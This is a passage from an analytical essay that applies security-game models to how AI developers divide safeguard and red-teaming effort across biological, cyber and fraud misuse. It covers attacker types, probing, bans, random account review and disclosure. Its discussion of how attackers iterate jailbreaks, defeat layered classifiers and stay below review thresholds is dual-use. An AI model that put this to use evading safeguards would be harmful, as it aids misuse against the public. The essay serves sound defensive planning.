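A defender can avoid this problem by planning for the worst case over the targets the attacker might pick, rather than over uncertain payoffs. This method doesn't use λ, so the defender can't get λ wrong. In a zero-sum game, the worst-case plan is the same as the plan built for a perfectly rational attacker, so the defender loses nothing against such an attacker by using it. The developer in the three-category example already has this protection.

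In other games, Yang and colleagues found that worst-case planning generally had the best worst result, but all three of their plans based on quantal response or a variant of it did better on average in all seven sets of payoffs. The worst-case plan uses coverage to guard against attacks that hardly anyone would choose, which leaves less for likelier ones.

Pita, John and colleagues proposed a compromise called MATCH in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*. The defender plans for an attacker who chooses his best target, but if he chooses a worse one, the defender's extra loss can be at most β (beta) times what the attacker gives up. Setting β to 0 gives the same guarantee as worst-case planning, and a very large β gives the plan for a perfectly rational attacker.

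In the Coast Guard example, MATCH with β at 1 splits the guard's time equally. An attacker who then chooses target 1 instead of target 2 lowers both players' payoffs by half a point.

| Plan | Coverage of targets 1 and 2 | Defender's payoff if attacker picks 1 | Defender's payoff if attacker picks 2 | Average payoff if λ is 0.76 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Perfectly rational attacker | 0.45, 0.55 | 0.64 | 2.27 | 1.45 |
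| MATCH, β = 1 | 0.50, 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.30 |
| Worst case | 0.52, 0.48 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |

The worst-case plan nearly doubles the guaranteed payoff, from 0.64 to 1.16, but gives up 0.29 on average if the attacker follows quantal response with a λ of 0.76. No plan gets more than 1.46 against that attacker. The plan for a perfectly rational attacker is therefore almost ideal here, although a defender who used it would wrongly expect 2.27.

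Pita and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, in which 363 people played 8,823 games. Over 100 new sets of payoffs, MATCH did significantly better than quantal response in 42 and significantly worse in six. The quantal response predictions were inconsistent with people's choices in 83 of the 100. When the researchers estimated λ again for 15 sets in which MATCH had done better, they got values from 0.01 to 1.39. The spread may be wider than usual because they chose those 15 from the sets where quantal response had failed, but it is still a strong reason not to use a λ from one setting in another.

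Nguyen and colleagues answered with their weighted model, which beat MATCH in 13 of 22 sets of payoffs and lost in one. Against an improved MATCH that used the same weights and a tuned β, it won five and lost three. With the intelligence experts as attackers, it won six and lost three against the original MATCH. So a good model of behaviour seems to help, but much of the benefit disappears when the alternative is a well-designed cautious plan or when the attackers differ from those who supplied the data.

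Kar and colleagues' experiment shows the danger of relying on a learned model too early. They used worst-case planning in the first round because they had no data. In the second round, every learned model except SHARP did significantly worse than continuing with the worst-case plan. On one map, the weighted model gave the defender −5.26, compared with −0.18 for the worst-case plan and −0.10 for SHARP. A developer should use worst-case planning for biological attacks, because a second round would be far too late to discover that a model was wrong. A learned model is more attractive for fraud, where attempts are common and each does limited harm.

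### Novices, opportunists and professionals

λ measures how reliably people choose what is best for them, not what they want. Giving novices a low λ and professionals a high one would therefore imply that an unskilled fraudster sometimes tries to make a virus by mistake. Quantal response makes more sense for choices within one person's project, such as which jailbreak to try or which company's model to use.

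The formula's predictions also depend on how the developer draws its categories. Suppose it splits fraud into ten kinds of scam, each still worth 10 to the attacker. With λ at 0.1, the predicted share of attacks that are fraud jumps from 7% to 44%, although nothing about the attackers has changed. Rahman and colleagues note that a variant called nested logit, which accounts for similarity between options, relaxes the assumption behind this problem but takes more computation. A developer that chose its categories partly for convenience would need something like it.

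Novices probably have a low λ when choosing between techniques, because they often can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Their mistakes mostly help the developer, but they also make it risky to leave an option unprotected just because it looks unattractive. Opportunists, who use whatever is available, may be more like the poachers in Kar and colleagues' game. Someone whose jailbreak worked last week will probably try something similar this week, so a fix that covers close variants should stop more of them than one that blocks a single prompt.

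Patient professionals come closest to the rational attacker. The intelligence officers' λ of 0.91 is a poor guide to how a state hacking group chooses, because its members can spend months comparing options and check each other's reasoning. For harms where such groups matter, it seems safer to assume they will find the weakest point.

Automated search could make less skilled attackers behave this way too. Suppose one jailbreak technique works 10% of the time and another 20%. An attacker who tries each once, keeps the one that did better and breaks ties at random will choose the better technique 55% of the time. If software tries each 100 times for him, he will choose it about 98% of the time. In the quantal response model, his λ has risen almost twentyfold, though he is no more skilled than before. OpenAI's automated attacker GPT-Red far outperformed human testers, which suggests how effective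 such software can be.

This makes perfect rationality a better assumption about how attackers choose techniques, at least where they can make many attempts before losing their accounts. It improves the assumption much less for the choice of harm category. Software can count how often a model answers a question about pathogens, but it can't easily test whether the answers would work in a laboratory. Attackers also still decide for themselves what they want to do.

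### What it would take to estimate λ for misuse

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of λ for people who misuse AI. Kim and colleagues say that learning attacker models from limited data, such as jailbreak logs and red-team records, "remains challenging". They also note that security games assume very strong adversaries, and suggest studying what a defender could guarantee against weaker, more realistic adversaries.

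Uncertainty about the attackers' payoffs might be a bigger obstacle to estimating λ than the number of observed attempts. In the three-category example, if λ were 0.1, about 100 observed choices would be enough to place it between roughly 0.06 and 0.14, provided the developer knew what each option was worth to the attackers. If the attackers valued an attack on fraud at 20 instead of 10, the same choices would imply a λ of about 0.22. The developer can't tell from choices alone whether attackers are responding strongly to small differences in value or weakly to large ones.

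A developer would therefore need to record which options each attacker had, which they tried, and how well the safeguards protected each option at the time. It would have to link the same person's accounts and include failed attempts, since successes alone would make attackers look more skilful than they are. It would also need protection to change for reasons unrelated to the attackers, such as when a random half of accounts gets a new classifier before the rest. Otherwise, it couldn't tell whether a change in safeguards caused a shift in attacks or was a response to one.

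A single λ could still mislead, because attackers may not all behave alike. Abbasi, Ben-Asher and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people in these games fall into distinct groups. Suppose half the attackers choose at random and half are perfectly rational. Under the equalised division, a sixth of attacks would target fraud, which matches a λ of about 0.05. But if fraud became the best option, with an expected gain of 35, it would draw 67% of attacks, while that λ would predict only 41%, so the developer would underestimate how many attacks a newly attractive weakness would draw.

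A bug bounty would be a cheap way to start estimating λ. The developer could offer different rewards for jailbreaks in different categories, tell participants roughly how strong each safeguard is, and watch where they spend their time. It would know the rewards because it set them. The estimate would describe bounty hunters, who don't risk prison, so the developer would still have to guess how far it applied to criminals.

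## What attackers can observe before they act

A developer that runs a bug bounty can tell participants how strong each safeguard is, but criminals have to find out for themselves. How much they can learn affects how the developer should divide its red-teaming effort and how much of that division it should keep secret.

### Knowing the odds but not the schedule

The attacker in a security game knows the probability that each target will be guarded, but not where the guards will be on a given day. Most work on these games assumes that he learns these probabilities from the history of daily assignments, as Rabinovich, Jiang and colleagues explain in *Information Disclosure as a Means to Security* (2015).

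Random patrols depend on attackers not knowing where the guards are. If a shop has two doors and its guard tosses a coin each night to choose which one to watch, a burglar who knows only that gets in half the time, but a burglar who can see where the guard is tonight gets in every time.

The assumption that attackers can't react to the day's deployment is fairly reasonable at an airport, because a serious attack takes too much preparation for anyone to look at today's checkpoints and strike at once. It is weaker for moving patrols. Vorobeychik, An and Tambe (2012) point out in *Adversarial patrolling games* that an attacker can often see where a patrol is now and work out where it might go next. A boat at one end of a harbour can't be at the other end a minute later, however random its timetable.

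The assumption that attackers watch before they attack fits AI misuse badly. Someone who types a prompt finds out whether it works at the same moment they get the answer, so watching and attacking happen in a single step.

### When the attacker sees nothing

Korzhyk and colleagues proved that the best strategy to commit to (the Stackelberg strategy) is often also a Nash strategy. This matters when attackers can't observe the defence, because committing to a plan then can't influence them and a Nash strategy seems the more natural choice. A Stackelberg strategy is always a Nash strategy if the attacker strikes only one target and a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any smaller part of that group. The Los Angeles airport police meet the second condition because each team covers one place at a time. Air marshals don't, because a marshal who flies out also has to fly back.

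One of their examples has four targets in two pairs, which we can think of as two round trips with a single marshal. Flights 3 and 4 are never worth more than 1 to the attacker, so he ignores them. The payoffs for the first trip are:

| Flight | Defender, if covered | Defender, if uncovered | Attacker, if covered | Attacker, if uncovered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | −2 | −3 | 3 | 4 |

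The defender would much rather face an attack on flight 1. If the marshal takes the first trip half the time, both flights are worth 3.5 to the attacker. Under the usual tie-breaking rule, an attacker who knows this picks flight 1, and the defender gets 9.5. But if the attacker can't observe anything, the marshal has no reason ever to take the second trip, so the only Nash strategy is to take the first trip every time. The attacker then strikes flight 2, and the defender gets −2.

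The disagreement disappears if the marshal can cover flight 2 without flight 1, because the same plan is then sound whether or not the attacker is watching. The best plan is to cover flight 2 every time and flight 1 two-thirds of the time, which makes each flight worth 3 to the attacker. If the attacker is watching, he picks flight 1 and the defender gets 9.67. If he isn't, he may strike flight 2, but the marshal is always there and couldn't do better by changing the plan.

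Even when the condition fails, planning for an attacker who watches can be the smaller mistake. In the earlier example of the marshal who has to fly both legs, an attacker who isn't watching might assume that the marshal always takes the first trip. He then strikes flight 2, and a marshal who takes the first trip only half the time gets −2.5 instead of −2. But if the attacker is watching, taking the first trip half the time gets the marshal 9.5, so it is the better choice if the chance that the attacker is watching exceeds about 4%. Failures also seem to be rare. Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games for each of many settings, and with a single attack the two strategies generally differed in fewer than 6% of them.

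They differed much more often when the attacker could strike two or three targets at once. At some targets, an attack would be a disaster and a guard would barely reduce the damage. Posting a guard there may send attackers elsewhere if they can see it, but if they can't, the guard does more good at another target. Korzhyk and colleagues analyse a game in which such a target gets two-thirds of the coverage when the attacker is watching and none when he isn't. Universal jailbreaks could put an AI developer in this situation.

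### When the attacker sees a little

Most real attackers have partial knowledge of the defences. *Security Games with Limited Surveillance* (An, Kempe and colleagues, 2012) models an attacker who starts with a belief about where the guards go, observes a fixed number of assignments, updates the belief and then attacks.

More observations can leave the attacker worse off. Suppose there is one guard, two doors worth 1 and 0.99, and an attacker who starts with no idea which door is better protected. If he looks once, he attacks the door where he didn't see the guard. The defender should then split the guard's time almost equally between the doors, which gives the defender an expected loss of 0.50. If the attacker looks twice, he may see the guard once at each door, conclude that they are equally protected and attack the more valuable one. The defender can exploit this by guarding that door 61%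 of the time, which cuts the expected loss to 0.47.

This plan is risky, though, because the defender gains 0.03 by guessing the number of looks correctly and can lose more than three times that by guessing wrong. The loss is 0.52 if the attacker looks only once and 0.60 if he knows the exact odds.

An and colleagues also ran simulations with five targets and payoffs between −100 and 100. When the attacker made five observations, a defender who assumed ten did 8.2 points worse than one who knew the true number. A defender who assumed one did 23.4 points worse, and one who assumed the attacker had perfect knowledge did 35.9 points worse.

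The strength of this case against the standard plan depends heavily on what attackers believe at the start. By default, the simulated attackers initially believed that all targets were equally well guarded, and gave that belief as much weight as 55 observations. The defender knew this, and much of its gain probably came from exploiting the mistake. The gain was smaller when attackers started with a more sensible guess about the defence.

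Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014), in *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers*, are much less worried about limited surveillance. They prove that in a zero-sum game, a defender who plans for a perfectly informed attacker never does worse against one who knows less. The defender may miss out on gains from the attacker's ignorance, but the upper limit on those missed gains roughly halves when the attacker makes four times as many observations, and it doesn't depend on the number of targets.

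The guarantee fails when the game isn't zero-sum. In the Coast Guard example with two targets, the defender made target 2 better for the attacker than target 1 by 0.06 points. An attacker who watched for 100 days and trusted his count would still wrongly prefer target 1 about 46% of the time, and the defender would average 1.49 instead of the expected 2.18.

Watching also takes time and risks arrest. A year after the first model, An, Brown and colleagues published *Security Games with Surveillance Cost and Optimal Timing of Attack Execution*, in which each observation reduces the attacker's payoff and he decides when to stop. After many observations, another one hardly changes his belief but reduces his payoff as much as the first did, so there is a limit to how long he will watch. Suppose the guard has five possible assignments, the attacker's payoffs for success and failure differ by at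 most 20 points, and each observation subtracts 0.4 points. If he starts with only a weak belief, he will make at most 45 observations. Doubling the deduction to 0.8 points lowers that maximum to 20.

In the simulations, when surveillance was expensive for the attacker, the defender's best plan put more coverage on the most valuable target. An attacker who stops watching early still thinks the targets are about equally protected, so he attacks the most valuable one.

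### Probing a released model

Attackers can read a developer's policies and system cards, but they don't see its testing budget. In July 2026, OpenAI named the three cyberattacks it most wanted to prevent: an intrusion into industrial control systems, a self-spreading attack on widely used software, and a multi-billion-dollar intrusion into international banking systems. It also warned that repeated attempts to chain exploits could lead to action against an account. An attacker can learn from this roughly where to expect resistance, but would learn more by trying a few prompts.

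A safeguard usually treats the same prompt the same way from one day to the next. Someone who probes a model therefore observes its remaining weaknesses directly, without needing to know how the developer divided its testing.

Probing also changes the best division of effort. In the earlier three-category example, the losses are 100 in biology, 40 in cyber and 10 in fraud. Coverage here is the share of attack techniques that the safeguards block. Suppose the attacker can try several unrelated techniques in one category and needs only one to work.

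| Tries | Best coverage of biology and cyber | Expected loss | Expected loss if the developer planned for one try |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.71, 0.29 | 28.6 | 28.6 |
| 2 | 0.79, 0.21 | 38.2 | 49.0 |
| 5 | 0.90, 0.10 | 40.0 | 81.4 |
| 10 | 0.95, 0.05 | 40.0 | 96.5 |

With five tries, the attacker is almost certain to succeed in cyber, so the best the developer can do is make biology no more attractive than cyber. To bring the loss back down to 28.6, the developer would need total coverage of 1.71 instead of 1. Limiting attackers to one try would therefore reduce the loss by the same amount as increasing coverage by 71%.

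Each attempt uses up a query and some of the attacker's time, and risks a ban. OpenAI expects people who want to cause severe biological harm to probe persistently, and it relies partly on frequent refusals and bans to slow them down. It may monitor a suspicious account more closely, block its requests more strictly, or suspend it. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can also attach an identifier to each user, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off everyone else.

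Bans work much better if new accounts are hard to get. Suppose each try has a 1% chance of success, an account survives five tries and a new one costs $20. An attacker would need 100 tries on average, or 20 accounts, at a cost of $400. That would put off somebody who hoped to make $200 from a scam, but not a ransomware gang. Doubling the price of an account would raise the attacker's costs as much as halving the chance that each try succeeds.

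Probing doesn't reveal everything. An attacker without a laboratory may not know whether an answer about a pathogen is correct. Attackers also can't tell whether anyone has noticed the probing, because a reviewer may close the account a week after the model answers.

### What a developer can randomise

Attackers have no daily schedule to guess, because repairs stay in place after release. If a developer chose at random which category to test next, its weak points would be harder to predict, but attackers could still find them almost as easily by trying prompts.

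Randomising a safeguard from one request to the next would usually be a mistake. If a classifier checked only a random half of requests, an attacker who sent the same prompt ten times would have a 99.9% chance of getting at least one through unchecked. Random checks work when attackers who get caught lose something they can't easily replace, such as an established account or their anonymity.

Account review is a better candidate for random selection. Suppose a monitoring system flags 1,000 accounts a day and staff have time to read 100 of them. If they always read the 100 most suspicious, an attacker who learns roughly where the cut-off is can stay just below it. If they read the top 50 and choose another 50 at random from the rest, the same attacker has about a 5% chance of being reviewed each day and about an 80% chance within a month. However, the accounts ranked 51st to 100th are no longer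 certain to be reviewed. That tradeoff seems worthwhile when attackers are patient, and less so when most of them are careless enough to reach the top of the list.

Kim and colleagues make a similar case for random audits of the human feedback that developers use to train models. They argue that even a small leak about a fixed audit pattern can help people evade the audits. Random audits would also give developers a fairer sample of what their users do, although attackers may plant misleading activity to influence what developers learn.

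### Disclosure and secrecy

Bier found that the defender in her model prefers to make its allocation public. A hidden guard can try to catch an attacker, but only a visible one can persuade him to go elsewhere. Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010) point out, however, that secrecy or deception can be better when the defender has private information, and that real attackers often probe a system several times before they succeed. *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games* (Guo, An and colleagues, 2017) studies the trade-off between secrecy and openness with a defender that disguises some of its resources.

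A defender can also gain by revealing part of what it knows. In an example from Rabinovich and colleagues, a reserve has two lowland pastures and two hill pastures. Its two rhinos graze in either the lowland pair or the hill pair, with one rhino in each pasture. The only ranger knows which pair they are in and can guard one pasture. A poacher gains 2 from killing a rhino, loses 1 if the ranger catches her and loses 0.5 if she finds no rhino. The reserve loses 10 for each rhino killed.

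Suppose the rhinos choose the lowlands 51% of the time and the ranger guards one of the two pastures at random. A trip to the lowlands is then worth 0.01 to the poacher, so she goes, and the reserve loses about 2.5 a day on average.

Now suppose that on 2% of days the ranger truthfully announces that the rhinos are in the lowlands, and otherwise says nothing. On the silent days, the rhinos are equally likely to be in either place, so a trip is worth nothing and the poacher has no reason to leave home. On the other days she goes to the lowlands and the expected loss is 5. The average loss falls to 0.1 a day. (If the poacher might go out even when she expects to gain nothing, the ranger can make the announcement slightly more often.)

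This works because a wasted trip leaves the poacher worse off without benefiting the reserve. Rabinovich and colleagues show that in a zero-sum game the defender should reveal nothing, because an attacker can always ignore information that doesn't help him.

For biological weapons, where a developer may reasonably treat the attacker's gain as its own loss, this is a good argument for saying very little about which safeguards are weak. Fraudsters are more like the poacher, since many would stay away if they expected to lose their time and accounts. A developer might therefore gain by publicising how often it catches them, as long as it doesn't explain how it detects them.

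OpenAI publishes only a summary of its internal safeguards report. This secrecy is most useful for hiding details that attackers would be slow to discover by probing, such as the thresholds that trigger an account review. It is less useful for hiding a weakness that a dozen prompts would expose. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check a developer's claims, and attackers have less reason to fear safeguards that no independent party has examined.

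### Testers who know more than attackers

Giving outside testers information in confidence avoids some of this trade-off. OpenAI let its private testers of GPT-5.6 see the classifiers' labels during testing and read the reasoning of the monitor that decides whether to block a reply. The UK AI Security Institute had the same information, plus the exact wording of the policies.

Feedback like this can save many tries. Suppose a prompt has to get past three layers of protection, and only one of ten approaches works on each. A tester who can see whether the prompt got past each layer can solve them one at a time, in at most 30 tries. An attacker who learns only whether the whole prompt worked must search 1,000 combinations, which takes about 500 tries on average. If each account lasts ten tries, the attacker will go through about 50 accounts.

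The institute often found universal jailbreaks within hours, but a criminal with the same skills might need much longer. The real difference is probably smaller than in this example, because attackers get clues from refusals and can share what they find. They can also download and study gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that OpenAI describes as similar to its monitor.

A failed attack under special access is fairly strong evidence, since an equally skilled attacker with less information would probably fail too in the same time. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists but is much weaker evidence of how soon a criminal would find it. The number of attackers also matters. If 1,000 people each have an independent one in 1,000 chance of finding a jailbreak, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will, and that person can share it.

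Kim and colleagues defend planning for a well-informed attacker as cautious, because a policy that survives a partial leak will probably survive milder conditions. This is a good reason to repair whatever privileged testers find, but a weaker one for dividing effort according to how quickly they find it. If the labels cut the search from 500 tries to 30 in cyber but only from 500 to 250 in biology, cyber would look far weaker than biology even though ordinary attackers would find them equally hard. A developer could check for this by giving some testers only ordinary access and comparing how long the two groups take in each category.

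## Several kinds of attackers, and attackers who can go elsewhere

The attacker in the three-category example has so far wanted to cause as much harm as possible. But most people who misuse AI models probably want money, and a developer can't tell what the owner of a new account wants. An attacker may also have accounts with other AI companies. The developer's uncertainty about motives and the attacker's ability to go elsewhere both change the best division of effort.

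### Attacker types and DOBSS

A Bayesian security game models uncertainty about who is attacking. It has several attacker types, each with its own payoffs and abilities, and the defender assigns each type a probability, called a prior. Because the attacker knows his own type but the defender knows only the priors, the defender must choose one set of coverages to use against all the types.

*Playing Games for Security* (Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues, 2008) introduced DOBSS (Decomposed Optimal Bayesian Stackelberg Solver), an algorithm for these games. ARMOR, the scheduler at Los Angeles airport, used it.

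DOBSS computes the best mixed strategy for the defender to commit to. For any set of coverages, each attacker type has a favourite target. One way to solve the game is to list every combination of favourites, find the defender's best coverages that produce each combination, and keep the best result. Two types and three targets give nine combinations, but 20 types and the same three targets give about 3.5 billion.

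DOBSS avoids the list by giving each type its own yes-or-no variables, one per target, which makes 60 variables for 20 types and three targets. Standard optimisation software can then rule out large groups of combinations without checking each one. The patent, *Optimizing a security patrolling strategy using decomposed optimal Bayesian Stackelberg solver*, describes the method as exact, meaning that it finds the best strategy rather than an approximation. No known method is fast on every large game of this kind, but a developer with a handful of types and categories wouldn't notice a slowdown.

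### A criminal and a harm-seeker

Suppose the developer in the example faces two types of attacker. One is a criminal who wants money, and the other is a harm-seeker, the attacker from the earlier versions.

| | Biology | Cyber | Fraud |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Developer's loss | 100 | 40 | 10 |
| Criminal's gain | 5 | 40 | 30 |
| Harm-seeker's gain | 100 | 40 | 10 |

The developer again has a total coverage of 1. If it faced only criminals, it could ignore biology, where they have little to gain. It would much rather they chose fraud than cyber, so it covers cyber just enough to make the two equally attractive and puts the rest on fraud:

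40(1 − x₂) = 30(1 − x₃), with x₂ + x₃ = 1.

This gives cyber a coverage of 0.57 and fraud a coverage of 0.43. The criminal would gain 17.1 from either. Under the usual tie-breaking rule, he chooses fraud, and the developer loses 5.7.

But a harm-seeker would find biology unprotected and cause a loss of 100. To protect biology, the developer has to take coverage from the other two categories while keeping fraud at least as attractive to the criminal as cyber. For every 0.01 it takes from fraud, it can take 0.0075 from cyber, so biology gains 0.0175. The loss from a harm-seeker then falls by 1.75 and the loss from a criminal rises by 0.1. If p is the probability that the attacker is a harm-seeker, the change is worth making when

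1.75p > 0.1(1 − p),

which means when p is above 2/37, or about 5.4%.

These terms stay the same as the developer moves more coverage, so it should keep moving it until the harm-seeker finds cyber as attractive as biology, which happens at coverages of about 0.71, 0.27 and 0.02. A harm-seeker then causes a loss of 29.3 and a criminal a loss of 9.8.

| Harm-seeker's share | Expected loss with coverage 0, 0.57, 0.43 | Expected loss with coverage 0.71, 0.27, 0.02 |
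|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| 5% | 10.4 | 10.7 |
| 6% | 11.4 | 10.9 |
| 10% | 15.1 | 11.7 |
| 20% | 24.6 | 13.7 |

Once the share passes 26%, fraud loses its last 0.02 and the best plan is the equalised division from the basic game.

### What the 5.4% threshold implies for priors

When the prior share of harm-seekers rises from 5% to 6%, biology goes from no coverage to most of it. Nobody could estimate that share so precisely, but this is little reason to distrust the method, because the two plans do almost equally well near the threshold. A developer whose estimate falls a point on the wrong side loses very little.

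A wrong choice matters more when the true share is further from the break-even point. If the true share is 1%, protecting biology unnecessarily adds 3.3 to the expected loss. If it is 20%, neglecting biology adds 10.9. A developer that can't decide whether the share is 1% or 20% should therefore protect biology.

More generally, the expected loss of each plan rises in a straight line with p, so the best plan depends on the average of the developer's estimates, not the most likely one. Suppose the developer sees a 90% chance that harm-seekers make up 1% of attackers and a 10% chance that they make up half. The average is 5.9%, just enough to justify protecting biology, even though the developer is fairly confident that the true share is far below the threshold.

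The threshold also depends on how bad a biological attack would be. If the loss were 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold would fall to about 0.6%. If the loss were a million times that from a fraud, the threshold would be about one harm-seeker in 1.75 million attackers. A developer therefore can't dismiss a type of attacker just because it is rare. Kim and colleagues say an auditor would have to define priors over failure modes, among other things, before using these games. I think the example shows why it is hard to set those priors separately from estimating severity.

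Combining the types into one average attacker is simpler but can produce a badly wrong plan, because no real attacker has the average payoffs. If 10% of attackers are harm-seekers, the average attacker gains 14.5 from biology, 40 from cyber and 28 from fraud. Even with the best coverage of cyber and fraud, he would gain more from either than from an unprotected biological attack. The developer would conclude that biology needs no coverage, when the best plan gives it 0.71.

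### One attacker or many

The game has a single attacker whose type is uncertain. But a popular AI model has many attackers at once, and the developer can be fairly sure that they include more than one type.

Having many attackers instead of one often makes no difference to the best division of effort. If the attackers act independently and their harms add up, 1,000 attackers of whom 100 are harm-seekers call for the same plan as one attacker with a 10% chance of being a harm-seeker. The priors become shares of all attempts rather than shares of people, because a fraudster who tries 500 times counts 500 times.

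It does make a difference if the developer cares about more than the total loss. Suppose exactly one of 20 attackers is a harm-seeker. That 5% share is below the threshold, so the plan with no coverage for biology has the lower total loss, 208.6 compared with 214.6. But under that plan a biological attack is certain to succeed. The other plan's total loss is 3% higher, but it reduces that chance to at most 29%. Many people would happily accept the higher total, which is an argument for giving biology more weight than its expected loss implies.

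Attackers can also affect each other. One may publish a jailbreak that others then use, so a skilled minority can make every type of attacker more capable. One group may also delay the developer's response to another. A classifier can check all requests at once, but reviewers busy with 10,000 fraudulent accounts may take longer to reach a more dangerous one.

### The attackers OpenAI plans for

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 comes close to listing attacker types. In biology, the company plans mainly for novices who want to acquire or make a known biological or chemical threat. It also considers experts who want to make, modify and use a known biological threat.

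In cybersecurity, the card lists mid-tier nation states, cyber terrorist groups and cybercrime operations. OpenAI thinks these attackers currently lack some of the skill, money, hardware or time needed for the three catastrophic attacks it most wants to prevent. It separately tries to stop what the card calls "spray and pray" operations, in which individuals and small groups with moderate skills and few resources attack large numbers of poorly protected systems and see what works.

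The list of attackers for GPT-6 Astra is longer. In biology, OpenAI asks how the obstacles differ for lone wolves, non-state groups, state programmes, insiders and autonomous AI agents. It worked through three scenarios in depth, each with a different pathogen and attacker. In cybersecurity, it considers well-resourced groups and smaller operations. It also considers attackers who split a harmful project into permissible steps across several accounts or products, or who take over a trusted user's account.

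These profiles would be a good start for a Bayesian game, because they describe what each attacker can do and what obstacles they face. The game also needs a probability for each attacker and an estimate of what each would gain, and OpenAI publishes neither. It also drew up the profiles separately for each category, so they can't show whether a cybercriminal who met stronger cyber safeguards would turn to something else. None of the profiles cover fraudsters, because the framework behind the cards doesn't track fraud.

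### Treating types differently

A developer can apply different protections to different users, which an airport checkpoint mostly can't do. If the developer in the example could tell criminals from harm-seekers and use the best coverage against each, its expected loss at the 5.4% threshold would fall from 10.8 to 6.9, a 36% reduction with no extra coverage. The achievable reduction is smaller, because a developer can adjust a classifier's strictness for each account but not the hours its testers have already spent.

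OpenAI does a version of this, with stricter refusals for risky accounts and looser limits for verified security professionals. Under normal safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of test requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit, which shows that a flaw is real. For users of Daybreak Blue, a programme for approved defenders, it completed 92%. If OpenAI couldn't tell the types apart, it would have to refuse most of those defenders or help most of the attackers.

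Attackers can respond by posing as somebody else. An approved defender's account is worth much more to a criminal than an ordinary one, so the better the programme works, the more reason criminals have to steal its members' credentials. OpenAI therefore requires individual members to use stronger account security.

### Who gets caught

The most obvious place to look for priors is the reports developers publish on misuse they have found. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). Those responsible included suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, spyware vendors, state propaganda institutions,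 and individuals with political motives.

One operation, apparently Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The operators used AI agents to monitor whether security products had detected their malware and, if so, to rebuild it until it was no longer detected. Another set of cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that programmers had left in the code.

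The same affiliate also ran an online shop for stolen payment cards. A developer might file the break-ins under cyber and the shop under fraud, but one person was doing both, like the criminal in the example, who gains 40 from one and 30 from the other. This is only one case, but it is decent evidence that some attackers move between these two categories. Nothing in these cases suggests that criminals like him move into biology.

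OpenAI's recent reports describe a different population of attackers. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June 2026, covers two clusters of accounts that probably originated in China, one of which posted comments blaming data centres for higher electricity prices. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, from August 2026, describes accounts that promoted a supposed expert institute in Israel and seem to have reached few people. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October, covers a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one that used fake journalists.

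All three are about influence operations, which OpenAI's framework for severe harm doesn't track. They probably reflect what one team of investigators was looking for, and anyone who used them to set priors would put most of the weight on propagandists.

### Attackers who don't get caught

The largest public dataset covers cyber misuse. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk by combining how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

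This dataset includes only attackers who used Anthropic's model, were noticed by its safeguards or investigators, and left enough detail for Anthropic to map their techniques. The 832 accounts are only some of those Anthropic banned for cyber misuse. The cases in the September report were filtered further, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones, which it says "aren't typical misuse".

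This can greatly bias a prior. Suppose 900 criminals and 100 harm-seekers misuse a model, and the developer catches half of the criminals but only a tenth of the harm-seekers, who are more careful. The developer has 450 criminals and 10 harm-seekers on file, so it estimates the harm-seekers' share at 2.2% when the true figure is 10%. In the example, it would leave biology unprotected and expect to lose 7.8. It would actually lose 15.1, when it could have lost only 11.7.

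Changes over time have the same problem. Suppose half of all attackers are high-risk all year, and the developer always catches 40% of the others. If it catches 20% of the high-risk ones in the first half of the year and 51% in the second, their share of its files will rise from 33% to 56%, as it did in the Anthropic data. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the increase. They also point to more users asking for help inside networks they had already broken into, as you would expect if attackers were becoming more dangerous. I doubt that detection improved enough to explain the whole rise, but the data can't rule it out.

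A developer that knew its detection rates could correct for them. In the example above, dividing 450 by 0.5 and 10 by 0.1 recovers the true numbers. The developer could estimate the rates by having testers open accounts and behave like each type of attacker, then counting how many its monitoring catches. These estimates would be too high if real attackers hide better than the testers, which is most likely for the professionals the developer most wants to count.

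The data also suggest that skill is a poor way to define attacker types. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Guru and colleagues found that technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score. The riskiest users stood out for what they wanted the model to do. Only 54 of the 832 users used it to move between machines inside a victim's network, and their average risk score was nearly ten points above the overall average.

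Attacker types based on goals would probably stay useful for longer than types based on skill. A model that can do the technical work narrows the skill gap between novices and experts, but it doesn't change whether an attacker wants to commit fraud or start an epidemic.

### Leaving for another system

An attacker who finds one model well protected may use another. Security researchers call switching to a different target or system "displacement". The attacker could choose a rival company's model, an older model from the same company, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. The developer of an open-weight model can train it to refuse harmful requests, but users can often remove the refusals with further training, and the developer cannot stop them by banning an account.

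Suppose another system is worth 20 to the harm-seeker, and there are no criminals. To drive him away, the developer has to reduce his expected gain to 20 or less in every category. That takes coverage of 0.8 in biology and 0.5 in cyber, but none in fraud, which was worth only 10 to him. With a total coverage of 1.3, the developer suffers no losses through its own model. But the harm-seeker uses the other system instead, and the world still loses 20.

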